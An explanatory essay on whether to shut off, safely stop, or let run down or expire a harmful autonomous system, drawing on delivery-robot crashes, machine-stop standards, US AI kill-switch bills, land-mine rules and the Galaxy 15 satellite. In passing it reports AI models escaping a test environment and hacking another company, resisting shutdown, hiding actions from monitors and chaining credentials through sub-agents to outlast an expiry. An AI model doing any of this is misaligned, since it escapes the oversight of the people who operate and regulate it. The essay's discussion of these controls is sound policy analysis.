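# Letting a Harmful Autonomous System Run Down or Shutting It Off

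## Ways in which a machine can stop

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works for long stretches without a person directing each step, such as a delivery robot, driverless taxi, satellite or software agent. When one has caused harm and is still running, somebody has to choose whether to shut it off immediately, bring it to a harmless condition first, or leave it running until its power or permission runs out. Few writers have discussed that choice as a single question, though engineers in several fields have had to settle parts of it.

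Suppose a delivery robot is driving itself along a city pavement. Its range sensor, which measures the distance to objects, is failing, and some of its readings are wrong. The robot knocks down a pedestrian and keeps moving. It has some hours of battery left and a radio link to the company that runs it.

In September 2023, a Starship Technologies robot at Arizona State University had just passed a parking attendant when it abruptly reversed and knocked her down, according to *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident*, a campus police report (Van Buhler, 2023). It drove forward a few feet, reversed towards her again while she lay on the ground, and stopped short of her. Then it went off along the pavement, starting and stopping, and a car turning into the garage almost hit it. Security video shows all of this happening in about three minutes. The robot had gone by the time the officer arrived, and an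 employee told him that 19 of the company's robots were out. Van Buhler mentions no attempt to stop the one that had hit her.

### Four ways of stopping

*Run-down* is when a machine stops because it has exhausted its power, hardware or some other resource it needs, without anyone acting to stop it. The robot in the example drives until its battery is flat and stops wherever it is, which could be a quiet stretch of pavement or the middle of a crossing. It runs down only if it isn't recharged, so a robot that returns to a charging dock by itself will never run down unless someone keeps it away from the dock.

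*Expiry* is stopping at a time fixed in advance, or when a required renewal does not come. The robot might need new permission to drive every ten minutes from its *operator*, the company that runs it. After the accident, the company stops sending permission. Expiry is easy to confuse with run-down because in both cases nobody presses a button at the end. But with expiry, the *designer*, the body that built the robot and decided how it can stop, chose the interval, and everyone can know to the minute when the stop is due. Some land mines fall between the two because their designers rely on a battery running out to make the mine inert.

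A *forced stop* is an outside command or power cut that ends operation as fast as possible. For example, an operator sends a kill command by radio, the motors lose power, and the robot rolls to a stop.

A *staged stop* happens in steps and takes longer. The robot pulls over to the edge of the pavement, saves its camera footage and sensor logs, and only then loses its power or its permission to drive. The edge of the pavement puts it in a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without creating new danger. For road vehicles, engineers call this a minimal risk condition.

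All four ways of stopping exist for software too. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with other software, runs down when it uses up its computing budget and expires when its login credentials lapse. In a staged stop, it would finish or cancel its open tasks and save its logs before losing access. Policymakers have adopted the phrase "kill switch" for the forced stop. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines this as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that people believe are contributing to an ongoing harmful event, and places such switches at many levels, from the chips up to the network. Someone can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and block one network address or many. The paper also notes that whoever has technical control of the switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the system, so it can be less obvious whom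 to contact than with the pavement robot.

### The stop categories of IEC 60204-1

Machine builders already have a vocabulary for how a stop proceeds. It comes from IEC 60204-1, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission for the electrical equipment of machines. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016) gives its scope as machines "not portable by hand while working". Whether or not it binds the maker of a given pavement robot, its categories describe such a robot well enough. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2018), the British edition, lists them:

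- Stop category 0: power to the actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement) goes immediately. The standard classes this as an uncontrolled stop.
- Stop category 1: the machine comes to rest under control, with power still available to its actuators, and the power goes once it is at rest.
- Stop category 2: the machine comes to rest under control and the power stays on.

Category 0, the forced stop, cuts the power immediately, but the machine can keep moving afterward. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from a motor drive manual, warns users to keep everyone out of the zone of operation while the machine coasts down.

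Category 1 is the shortest form of staged stop, in which the machine brakes and then switches off. The staged stop defined above also includes pulling over to a chosen spot and saving records.

A category 2 stop is a staged stop that leaves out the last step, cutting power to the motors. *Stop Categories*, by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, adds that the arm stays on its planned path while it slows down, which is useful when leaving the path would mean hitting something. A delivery robot stopped this way stands still with its motors live. That may be a safe state for an hour, but the stop is incomplete because a faulty command could set the robot moving again.

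Running down has no stop category because no command triggers it. It ends much like a category 0 stop, with the motors losing power, but nobody chooses the moment, and a weakening battery may slow the robot first.

Expiry has no category of its own for a different reason. The categories describe how a stop proceeds, and expiry is what triggers the stop, so a designer can pair it with any of the three. For example, the BSI standard requires a radio-controlled machine to stop automatically when it has lost its control link for a set time, which the designer derives from a risk assessment. According to a note, the machine may first have to go to a predetermined state so that stopping does not create a hazard. The return of the signal must not restart the machine; restarting requires a deliberate action, such as pressing a start button.

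Under a note to the categories, it can be enough to remove only the power that produces torque or force, for instance by declutching. A robot built this way could undergo a category 0 stop while its computer, cameras and memory keep running. A fast stop therefore need not destroy the records if the designer separated the circuits, but it may if one switch cuts everything.

Even the emergency stop, the red button on a factory machine, does not always simply cut the power. The standard allows the designer to choose category 0 or category 1 based on a risk assessment, and calls for a stop as quick as practicable "without creating other hazards". Machines on which removing power would add risk may instead stop under control and keep their power, as long as a monitor checks that they stay at rest and safely cuts the power if they do not. All these clauses guard against *stopping harm*, which is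 harm caused by the act of stopping, such as when a delivery robot shuts off in a bus lane.

### Degraded hardware

*Degraded hardware* means sensors, actuators, batteries or processors that still work but less reliably than their designer intended. The robot's range sensor is degraded.

Degradation tends to shorten the time the machine has left. A worn battery empties sooner, and a worn motor may seize before the battery runs out. This makes waiting look a little better, but it also makes the wait harder to predict, because the gauge used to estimate the remaining hours is part of the same ageing machine.

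Each remaining hour can become more dangerous as a machine runs down. A robot with a working range sensor and three hours of charge may well be safer to leave alone than one with a faulty sensor and twenty minutes. The severity of a collision depends on the robot's weight and speed. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, cites crash-test studies in which robots of 60 kilograms moving at 11 kilometres an hour could cause severe injuries, especially to children, and puts the usual upper limit for pavement robots at 45 kilograms. Not every fault increases the danger, since a robot with a failing drive motor, for example, may barely move.

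Just after an accident, it is often unclear whether a degraded part was to blame. On 26 October 2026, a Starship-built robot entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit it, injuring up to nine passengers, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). In El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, acknowledges that the robot's light sensor did not work properly. He also mentions darkness, a lit billboard behind the traffic lights, and pedestrian and vehicle signals that lined up from where the robot stood. These conditions could mislead a robot with no faults. If the sensor was the cause, that one robot should be stopped, but if the junction was, stopping one robot does little because every robot that crosses there at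 night is a risk. Starship seems to have allowed for the wider risk, since it rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

Degradation can also reach the stop mechanism. A *stop failure* is a stop that someone ordered or expected but that did not end the machine's activity. The four ways of stopping depend on different parts, so a given fault does not threaten them equally:

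- A forced stop by radio needs a working radio and a circuit that obeys it.
- A staged stop needs almost everything. To pull over, the robot has to steer past the person it has just knocked down, using the range sensor that may have caused the accident.
- Expiry needs a clock and a circuit that halts the robot when no renewal comes. A dead radio link brings the stop on.
- Run-down needs nothing to work, which is its one clear advantage on a badly damaged machine.

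The BSI standard deals with part of this problem by requiring a warning to the operator before a weak signal or a low battery makes them lose control of a radio-controlled machine. The warning gives the operator some time to order a stop while the order can still get through, but it doesn't help with a robot whose brakes have worn out.

### What the harm adds

Owners decide whether to retire a worn machine mainly by weighing the cost of repair against its remaining use. After an accident, other considerations also apply.

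A collision is evidence that the machine is unsafe, though how strong the evidence is depends on what else people know. Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026) reports that after the Tallinn crash, Aaviksoo pointed to 11 million deliveries and 24 million kilometres, and said that the company's robots had passed the same junction more than 4,000 times without trouble. Against such a record, one collision is weak evidence that the whole design is bad. But the record does not show that a robot with a known fault is safe, since nearly all of those kilometres presumably came from robots without that fault. The robot in the example had a known fault, because its sensor was already failing before it hit somebody.

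The victim may also have a claim. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that the attendant in Arizona has sued Starship, nearly three years after the event. In Tallinn, according to Daily Baltic, the municipal transport company argued that leaving the scene of a traffic accident without meeting a participant's legal duties may be an offence. The owner of a worn-out robot can normally scrap it, wipe it or sell it for parts without asking anyone, but after an accident other people have an interest in what happens to it.

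The way a robot stops may determine whether its records survive. According to Van Buhler, a Starship representative in Arizona told police that footage would take about 24 hours after the robots had returned to their dock, so officers used the campus cameras in the meantime. In Tallinn, the two sides disagree about what the robot did after the collision. The transport company says it drove away. According to El Cronista, Aaviksoo replied that it stayed for about ten minutes and then contacted the support team so that it could be moved off the road. The robot's logs could help settle the matter.

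How much a delay matters depends on whether the harm is over. If the robot has a person's arm under its wheel, each second adds to the injury, and a stop that takes a minute is too slow. If it has hit someone and driven on, the remaining danger is that it will injure someone again. Bystanders can misjudge whether the harm is over. Someone watching in Arizona would have thought it was when the robot pulled away from the woman, but a few feet further on it reversed towards her again. Harm can also continue after the machine stops, through a *residual effect* such as a task the system had already queued. A stopped system has therefore not always reached *quiescence*, the condition in which no action begun under a withdrawn permission can still take effect.

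### Three positions, and two moments of choice

There are three recurring positions on the robot and systems like it. The first is that whoever can cut it off should do so immediately, because it has proved dangerous and every further minute endangers someone who never agreed to the risk. The second is that it should enter a safe state and save its records before it loses power, because an abrupt stop can injure people and destroy evidence. The third is that it may be left to run down or expire, with people kept out of its way, because it will stop anyway and interfering with a damaged machine is also dangerous.

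Each of these can be a rule that a designer sets before any accident or a decision that an operator makes after one. A designer who picks a stop category from a risk assessment is choosing for every robot of that model, on every street, without knowing which part will fail. An operator responding to an accident knows where the robot is, roughly what is wrong with it and that somebody is on the ground, but can use only the stops that the designer built in. The first position is therefore unavailable if there is no working kill command.

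A person can therefore judge the rule and the case differently without contradiction. Someone might want every delivery robot to run on a ten-minute permission, as a backstop in case the radio fails, and still want the operator in the example to cut the power now instead of waiting for the permission to expire.

Bystanders have limited means of stopping a machine. According to News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026), a delivery robot hit a cyclist in Jersey City and broke his shoulder. A witness blocked the robot with her leg while she took photographs, but it then continued on its way.

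## The case for shutting it off at once

The witness in Jersey City could only use her leg to stop the robot, but the company that runs a pavement robot can usually stop it with a command. People who favour shutting it off at once think the company should send that command as soon as it hears of a collision, before anyone has worked out what went wrong.

### The argument

After a collision, the company can no longer reasonably assume that the robot will detect a person in its path, and it does not yet know whether the sensor, the software or the layout of the street was at fault. If the company leaves the robot running, it is relying on software and hardware that may just have failed. In Arizona, the robot reversed towards the attendant a second time before anyone could have found out why it had done so the first time.

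An operator can't be sure how long the robot will last, because its battery gauge may be wrong and it may recharge itself. If the system is a software agent, the operator may wait indefinitely, because it can run for as long as somebody pays for its computing.

Waiting for the robot to run down, when someone could stop it, also leaves to chance where and when it stops. Leaving a dangerous robot running is a much worse mistake than stopping a sound one. A stranger may end up with a broken shoulder, whereas stopping a sound robot only delays some deliveries and means an employee has to fetch it. The difference is this large partly because a small robot can stop almost anywhere without hurting people, unlike a driverless taxi on a motorway.

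American politicians applied similar reasoning to AI systems in 2026. In July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its experimental models had left a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* quotes Lieu as arguing that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that people need a way to keep such systems from causing catastrophic harm. By August, he was urging passage before the end of the year, arguing that advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*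 compares the bill to keeping both hands on the wheel and a foot ready at the brake.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disputes that the Hugging Face breach showed a system going wrong. He told Reason that by most accounts the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". If so, the fault lay with the people who set the task, and the harm is weaker evidence of bad judgement by the system. The rest of the argument still holds, because an intrusion does the same damage whether or not the intruder is following instructions. But the task would have to stop too, because a company that gives it to another agent should expect the same result, just as stopping one robot in Tallinn would not have fixed a confusing junction.

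### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days from enactment to make a rule for the largest AI companies. Each company would have to keep the technical ability to:

- stop inference, the process by which a trained model produces its output;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
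- shut the system down.

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu summarizes the bill as requiring developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. On throttling, however, the bill requires the Secretary only to *consider* mandating a graduated framework, in which a company could slow the system, disable one of its capabilities, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. A Secretary could therefore write a rule that requires companies to be able to shut a system down but not to slow it.

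The bill covers a system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It also requires that the company offer the system to third parties and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill would almost certainly not cover a delivery-robot company.

A "covered incident" can be any of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
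- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Once the Secretary has determined that an incident occurred and consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a full shutdown. Because the government might not hear of an incident for two weeks, the company itself would have to carry out any stop in the first minutes or hours. The federal order would serve as a backstop if the company had not acted.

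When the company receives an order, it must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its telemetry (the data recorded about its operation). It must also notify users where practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied, which the department then verifies by audit, inspection or other forensic review. The duty to preserve this material partly answers the concern that a fast stop destroys evidence. Stopping a model does not in itself erase its weights, so a company can usually stop it first and still keep them.

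The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the system stays off in the meantime. If the Secretary does not respond within five days, the request counts as denied under the bill. The company may also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill reflects the case for shutting a system off at once, since any dispute over whether the shutdown was right takes place afterward.

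A company that breaks the law can be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violates the emergency-order provisions. The company must first get notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $20 million is about two weeks' income from the system, and for a much larger company it is far less. A company that corrects a trivial violation or a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it has not violated the law.

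The bill covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", red-teaming being deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have covered the incident that its sponsors cite most often. Timing may explain this gap, since the draft is stamped 13 July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure. That date also counts against the charge, reported by Reason, that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to that one incident.

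### The other proposals, and where they stand

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require a kill switch in advanced models but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy refused, saying another study would mean more delay.

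The thresholds in Lieu's bill answer much of Paul's objection, because they put the duty on a few very large companies. A small medical-software firm would not need its own switch, though it could still lose its service if that service relied on a model that someone else shut down.

On 24 September, Representative Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name as Kennedy's, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. A fourth bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the power to the Commerce Department instead. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unlike Lieu's bill, it would let the government act before an incident and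 would cover systems that a company uses only internally.

None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. He wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which he would have to introduce the bill again. He will be in a stronger position then, because he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus and his party won both chambers in November. But Donald Trump, who is still president, has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican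 partner.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September directing state officials to study whether a mandatory kill switch for the most advanced models is feasible. He said he was acting because the federal government had failed to, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order also asks officials to consider placing independent auditors inside AI laboratories and requiring companies to report loss-of-control incidents. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The new order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. It does not require any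 company to install a kill switch, and such a requirement would still need legislation.

### Who holds each switch

The bills mostly treat a kill switch as something an AI company has. But Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, describe switches that can be put in many places, from chips to networks. They call these places *intervention levels*, and whoever controls the switch at each one an *intervention owner*.

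The table gives a simplified version for three levels. The holders are the usual ones in practice, and the actions in the last row come from the AI Kill Switch Act.

| Level | Usual holder | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre |
| Network | Network or cloud provider | Block one address | Cut connections between many addresses |
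| Model access | Developer or hosting company | Suspend one account | Stop the model for all users |

The best way to shut a system off depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model through an ordinary account, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the person's network address, restricting access to the model or disconnecting chips. Another option is to block the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing is harder to stop, since nobody may know at first where it is running. Several owners may have to coordinate several broad actions. Broader actions cut off service to more bystanders, but an operator who insists on acting within a minute may have no narrower option.

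Before giving an order, an official would need to know where the incident is coming from, which action would halt it with the least disruption, and who can carry it out. The official would also need a way to verify the result, because a command can fail and, as Semafor notes, capable models can take steps to resist being switched off.

The abilities that Lieu's bill requires mainly concern running a model and letting people use it, which suits a system that a company serves from its own computers. An order to the developer would not by itself halt a copy on somebody else's machine. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, a cybersecurity company, makes a similar point to ITPro, saying that AI runs in data centres, on networks and on laptops, and that you would have to find all of it before you could shut it down. This is a serious difficulty for switching off AI in general, but it matters less for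 the pavement robot or a single agent on a known server, where the operator knows what to stop.

### Who may order a shutdown, and of what

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who activates the kill switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified.

The bills disagree about who should decide on a shutdown. Kennedy would leave the decision to the company, Lieu's bill would let Homeland Security overrule it, and the FRONTIER Act would give Commerce an emergency power. If Congress passed both House bills as introduced, two departments could order shutdowns under different tests. The company knows its system best and can act fastest, but it also loses money by stopping. It therefore seems sensible to let the company act on its own and have the government step in when it doesn't, which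 is roughly what Lieu's bill does. Even then, the company would control the switch, and DW observes that the scheme would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies.

The AI Kill Switch Act is less clear about what an order would shut off. It requires the action to be proportionate but includes no test for choosing between, for example, suspending one account and stopping the model for everyone. The Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rule, but the clause on emergency orders does not repeat that requirement. Adding CSET's question about the least disruptive action to that clause would be an easy fix.

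The bill's test for when to act is clear in some places and loose in others. Ten deaths or $100 million of damage is a high threshold that officials can check. But the definition of a loss-of-control scenario requires no harm, only that a system pursue an unintended goal outside testing. The bill gives serious examples, such as a system subverting its monitoring or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but it does not limit the definition to them. A supporter can fairly reply that it is too late to act once people have died, but this differs from the argument about the pavement robot, which had already hit someone.

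A loose trigger also makes Thierer's worry about misuse plausible. He told Reason that a mandated switch over an information technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and raised the First Amendment, which protects speech. Reason mentions a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because central control could threaten speech and create a single point of failure. Lieu's bill reduces the risk of a single point of failure by spreading the switches among companies. It also requires a report to Congress on every order and allows court review. But an order could still threaten speech by cutting millions of people off from a tool they use to read and write, and the company would have to obey before a judge reviewed it.

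Even without a kill-switch law, the government can sometimes block access to a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic, another large AI company, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A law with a defined trigger and a right of appeal may restrain officials more than leaving them to rely on powers meant for trade.

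Thierer also expects a legal minimum to become a "false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's requirements and no longer competing to do better. Whether that would be a loss depends on what companies do now. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, a software company, in which 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60 per cent Kiteworks had forecast. A minimum would be an improvement for organisations like these. But they are mostly users of AI, and the survey does not show that the few large developers covered by Lieu's bill lack an off switch, so Thierer could still be right about those developers.

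He also objects that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so the bill would burden American companies while their rivals carried on. Reason likens the bill to the American rules on commercial drones, under which years of waiting for approval let China get ahead. The comparison is loose, because drone makers needed permission before flying, while Lieu's bill requires no approval before a company releases a model. Keeping a switch ready would burden companies, but probably much less than years of delay.

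Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The remark in the title continues "created in the US", which suggests a worry that a British switch would stop British systems while American ones kept running. That is a good reason to doubt that a switch could protect Britain from a system run in California, but it has little bearing on a system doing harm in Britain under a British operator, who could still switch it off.

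## The case for letting it run down or expire

A forced stop works only if somebody knows about the harm and a command reaches the system. People who favour run-down or expiry usually start from situations in which one of these conditions isn't met. They may be claiming that designers should build an ending into every autonomous system, so that it stops even if nobody acts, or that an operator may leave a system alone after it has caused harm, because it will eventually stop by itself.

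Built-in endings have wide support. Governments have written them into the law on land mines, a satellite manufacturer adopted them after one of its spacecraft stopped obeying commands, and software engineers use them whenever they issue a login that expires. Far fewer people defend leaving a harmful machine alone, and those who do usually defend it because the machine is out of reach, nearly out of power, or dangerous to interrupt. If a delivery robot has tipped onto its side and its wheels are spinning with five minutes of charge left, a passer-by would be sensible to keep back and wait. Waiting would be much harder to defend if the robot were driving along a busy pavement and its operator had a working stop command.

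### Land mines that end themselves

A land mine is about the simplest autonomous weapon. After soldiers have laid it, nobody chooses its victims, and it can injure people long after the war is over. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which regulates mines but does not ban them, tries to limit how long that danger lasts. States adopted it on 3 May 1996 and it entered into force on 3 December 1998, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

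The International Committee of the Red Cross published the full text in ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005). It defines three ways for a mine to end itself:

- A *self-destruction mechanism* automatically destroys the mine.
- A *self-neutralization mechanism* automatically makes the mine inoperable but leaves it whole.
- A *self-deactivating* mine becomes inoperable through "the irreversible exhaustion of a component", for example a battery, that it needs in order to work.

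Self-destruction on a timer is a kind of expiry, and self-deactivation is a planned run-down. The run-down must be irreversible, because a mine that could recharge its battery could not be relied on to stay inactive.

The protocol sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, or that soldiers lay outside fenced and guarded areas. No more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With self-destruction and the backup combined, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still be able to function after 120 days.

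Suppose an army scatters 1,000 mines that only just meet both limits. After 30 days, 900 have destroyed themselves. By day 120 only one may still work, so the backup has to disable 99 of the remaining 100. If better timers left only 20 mines after 30 days, the backup would have to disable 19 of them, or 95 per cent. The protocol sets no limit between day 30 and day 120, so up to 100 working mines could lie there for as long as those three months.

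Mines whose timers fail may not be typical. A hard landing could damage both mechanisms, in which case multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates the chance that both fail. A fault such as a battery that is dead from the start is less worrying because, although it may stop the timer from working, it also disables the mine.

American Gator mines, which aircraft scatter from canisters, are designed both to expire and to run down. Before take-off, the ground crew sets them to self-destruct after 4 hours, 15 hours or 15 days. If a mine fails to self-destruct, its battery should be flat after 40 days. When the United States loosened its mine policy in January 2020, Pentagon officials said an American mine had a six in a million chance of still being active after its set period. American forces used about 117,000 Gator mines in the 1991 Gulf War. At that rate, fewer than one of them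 should have stayed active.

The evidence from Kuwait suggests a much higher failure rate. One of the battlefield's seven sectors contained 1,046 unexploded Gator mines, 841 of them anti-personnel and the rest anti-vehicle. Those 841 were 3 per cent of all the anti-personnel Gators used in the war. If each of the other six sectors held as many, the failure rate would be about 21 per cent, twice what the protocol later allowed. This estimate is crude because the sectors may have differed.

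These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the Pentagon was counting mines that could still function, while the figure from Kuwait is for mines that had not exploded. Most of the mines in the Kuwait figure may have had flat batteries. But a farmer who finds one cannot tell, and a mine with a flat battery still contains its explosive. Clearance workers reported that some of these leftover mines went off with no apparent trigger, and suspected the desert heat. The anti-vehicle Gator also explodes if its battery falls to a certain low voltage, so letting it run down can set it off.

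Under the protocol, whoever laid the mines remains responsible for them even if they have timers. After active hostilities, the party in control of the area must clear, remove, destroy or maintain them without delay. The ICRC's legal summary, *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, lists removal alongside duties to record the mines' locations and warn civilians. The protocol also prohibits a self-deactivating mine whose anti-handling device, which sets off the mine when someone tampers with it, can keep working after the mine itself no longer can. Such a device could kill the person sent to remove a mine that had supposedly run down.

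The rules for anti-vehicle mines are looser. The protocol requires those scattered by aircraft or artillery to have a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a backup, but both only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no limits on their failure rates.

Many governments thought these rules were too weak. After failing to agree on a total ban in 1996, they negotiated a separate treaty, the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines with no exception for those that self-destruct or deactivate. Critics add that calling such mines safe may encourage armies to use more of them. Even the weaker protocol supports these mechanisms only as a backup. It allows mines to stay in place during the fighting but requires someone to deal with them afterward.

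### Waiting for Galaxy 15 to lose power

Galaxy 15 is a communications satellite that relayed television channels to North America. On 5 April 2010 it stopped responding to its operator, Intelsat, but its transmitters stayed on and its solar panels kept facing the Sun. Intelsat could no longer hold it in position, so it drifted east along the geostationary belt, the ring above the equator where satellites appear to stand still. It kept rebroadcasting the signals it picked up, which could include those meant for satellites it was passing.

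According to The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010), Intelsat sent the satellite between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to shut it off, and then a stronger signal to overload its power system. Both attempts failed, so Intelsat had to wait, which the article calls a "failsafe option." Galaxy 15 used spinning wheels to stay pointed at the Earth. The wheels could absorb only a limited amount of momentum before controllers had to relieve them, and the controllers could no longer do so. When the wheels reached their limit, the satellite would turn away from the Sun and its batteries would drain.

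Intelsat and the manufacturer, Orbital Sciences, expected this to happen in August. In October the satellite was still transmitting because time in the Earth's shadow had slowed the process, according to SpaceNews, a trade publication. On 17 December it lost its lock on the Earth for long enough that its batteries ran low and its main payload switched off. It regained the lock about 12 hours later. Tobias Nassif, an Intelsat vice president, told SpaceNews on 22 December that he expected a complete shutdown within weeks.

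The battery drained completely the next day, as Chow (2010) reported in *'Zombie' Satellite Comes Back to Life*. The satellite then reset itself, began accepting commands again, and went into safe mode. The people who knew it best had made one forecast that was about four months too early, then another that was weeks too late.

Galaxy 15's payload switched off 256 days after Intelsat lost command of the satellite. Over the whole episode, Intelsat and its neighbours had to manage 15 passes, and Galaxy 15 came within 0.4 degrees of another satellite on two of them, according to SpaceNews. They kept the signals apart by rerouting them through large ground antennas. The Federal Aviation Administration lost a navigation service for Alaskan air traffic when the satellite drifted too far, although a complete shutdown in April would have ended that service sooner. Data Center Dynamics (2022) also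 mentions a possible outage on a National Weather Service data feed. Intelsat put its operating cost at under $1 million, plus thousands of hours of staff time, according to Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*.

Waiting did fairly little harm here, largely because the harm was radio interference and the satellite's path was predictable, so operators of nearby satellites had weeks to prepare for each pass. A pedestrian would not get that warning about a faulty delivery robot. Intelsat also had no working way to stop the satellite, so its experience shows that letting a system run down can be a tolerable last resort, but gives little reason to prefer it to a shutdown that works.

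Neither company wanted to depend on it again. They designed new software that gives Galaxy 15 and other satellites of its type an expiry. The payload shuts down automatically if it has not received specific commands from the ground for 21 days.

Intelsat lost command of the same satellite on 10 August 2022, regained it on 14 August and lost it again a day later. The payload stopped transmitting on 31 August. Via Satellite (2022) reports that engineers shut it down, but Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down as satellite continues to spiral out* (2022) attributes the shutdown to the automatic timer. Seradata's account is more plausible because Intelsat could no longer command the satellite and had told the American communications regulator that the payload would switch itself off if no command arrived by 31 August.

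The timer cut the unwanted transmission from more than eight months to three weeks. A shorter timer would have cut it further, but might have switched off a healthy satellite after a fault on the ground, or during the days or weeks that operators can go without needing to send a command. The timer did not stop the satellite from drifting. Via Satellite reports that Intelsat considered the risk of a collision minimal but was still arranging fly-bys with other operators to avoid one.

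### Permissions that lapse

An expiry is easier to build into a software agent than into a satellite, because agents usually depend on other people's services. To send an email or move money, an agent has to present a credential, a piece of data showing that it has permission. The credential's *time-to-live* is how long it works. After that, the email service or the bank refuses the agent's requests.

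The main advantage of expiry over a forced stop is that nobody has to find the agent. To withdraw a permission early, an operator may have to contact every service that accepts it, and can miss one. With an expiry, each service needs only a clock and the credential's expiry date. The service should check the date itself, because the agent's own checking code may be faulty.

Delegation can undo the protection that an expiry time provides. Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent permission to act until noon. At 11:50 the agent starts a second agent to compare prices and gives it a new one-hour credential, which lasts until 12:50. At 12:45 the second agent does the same for a third. The chain can continue indefinitely this way, even though no credential in it lasts more than an hour.

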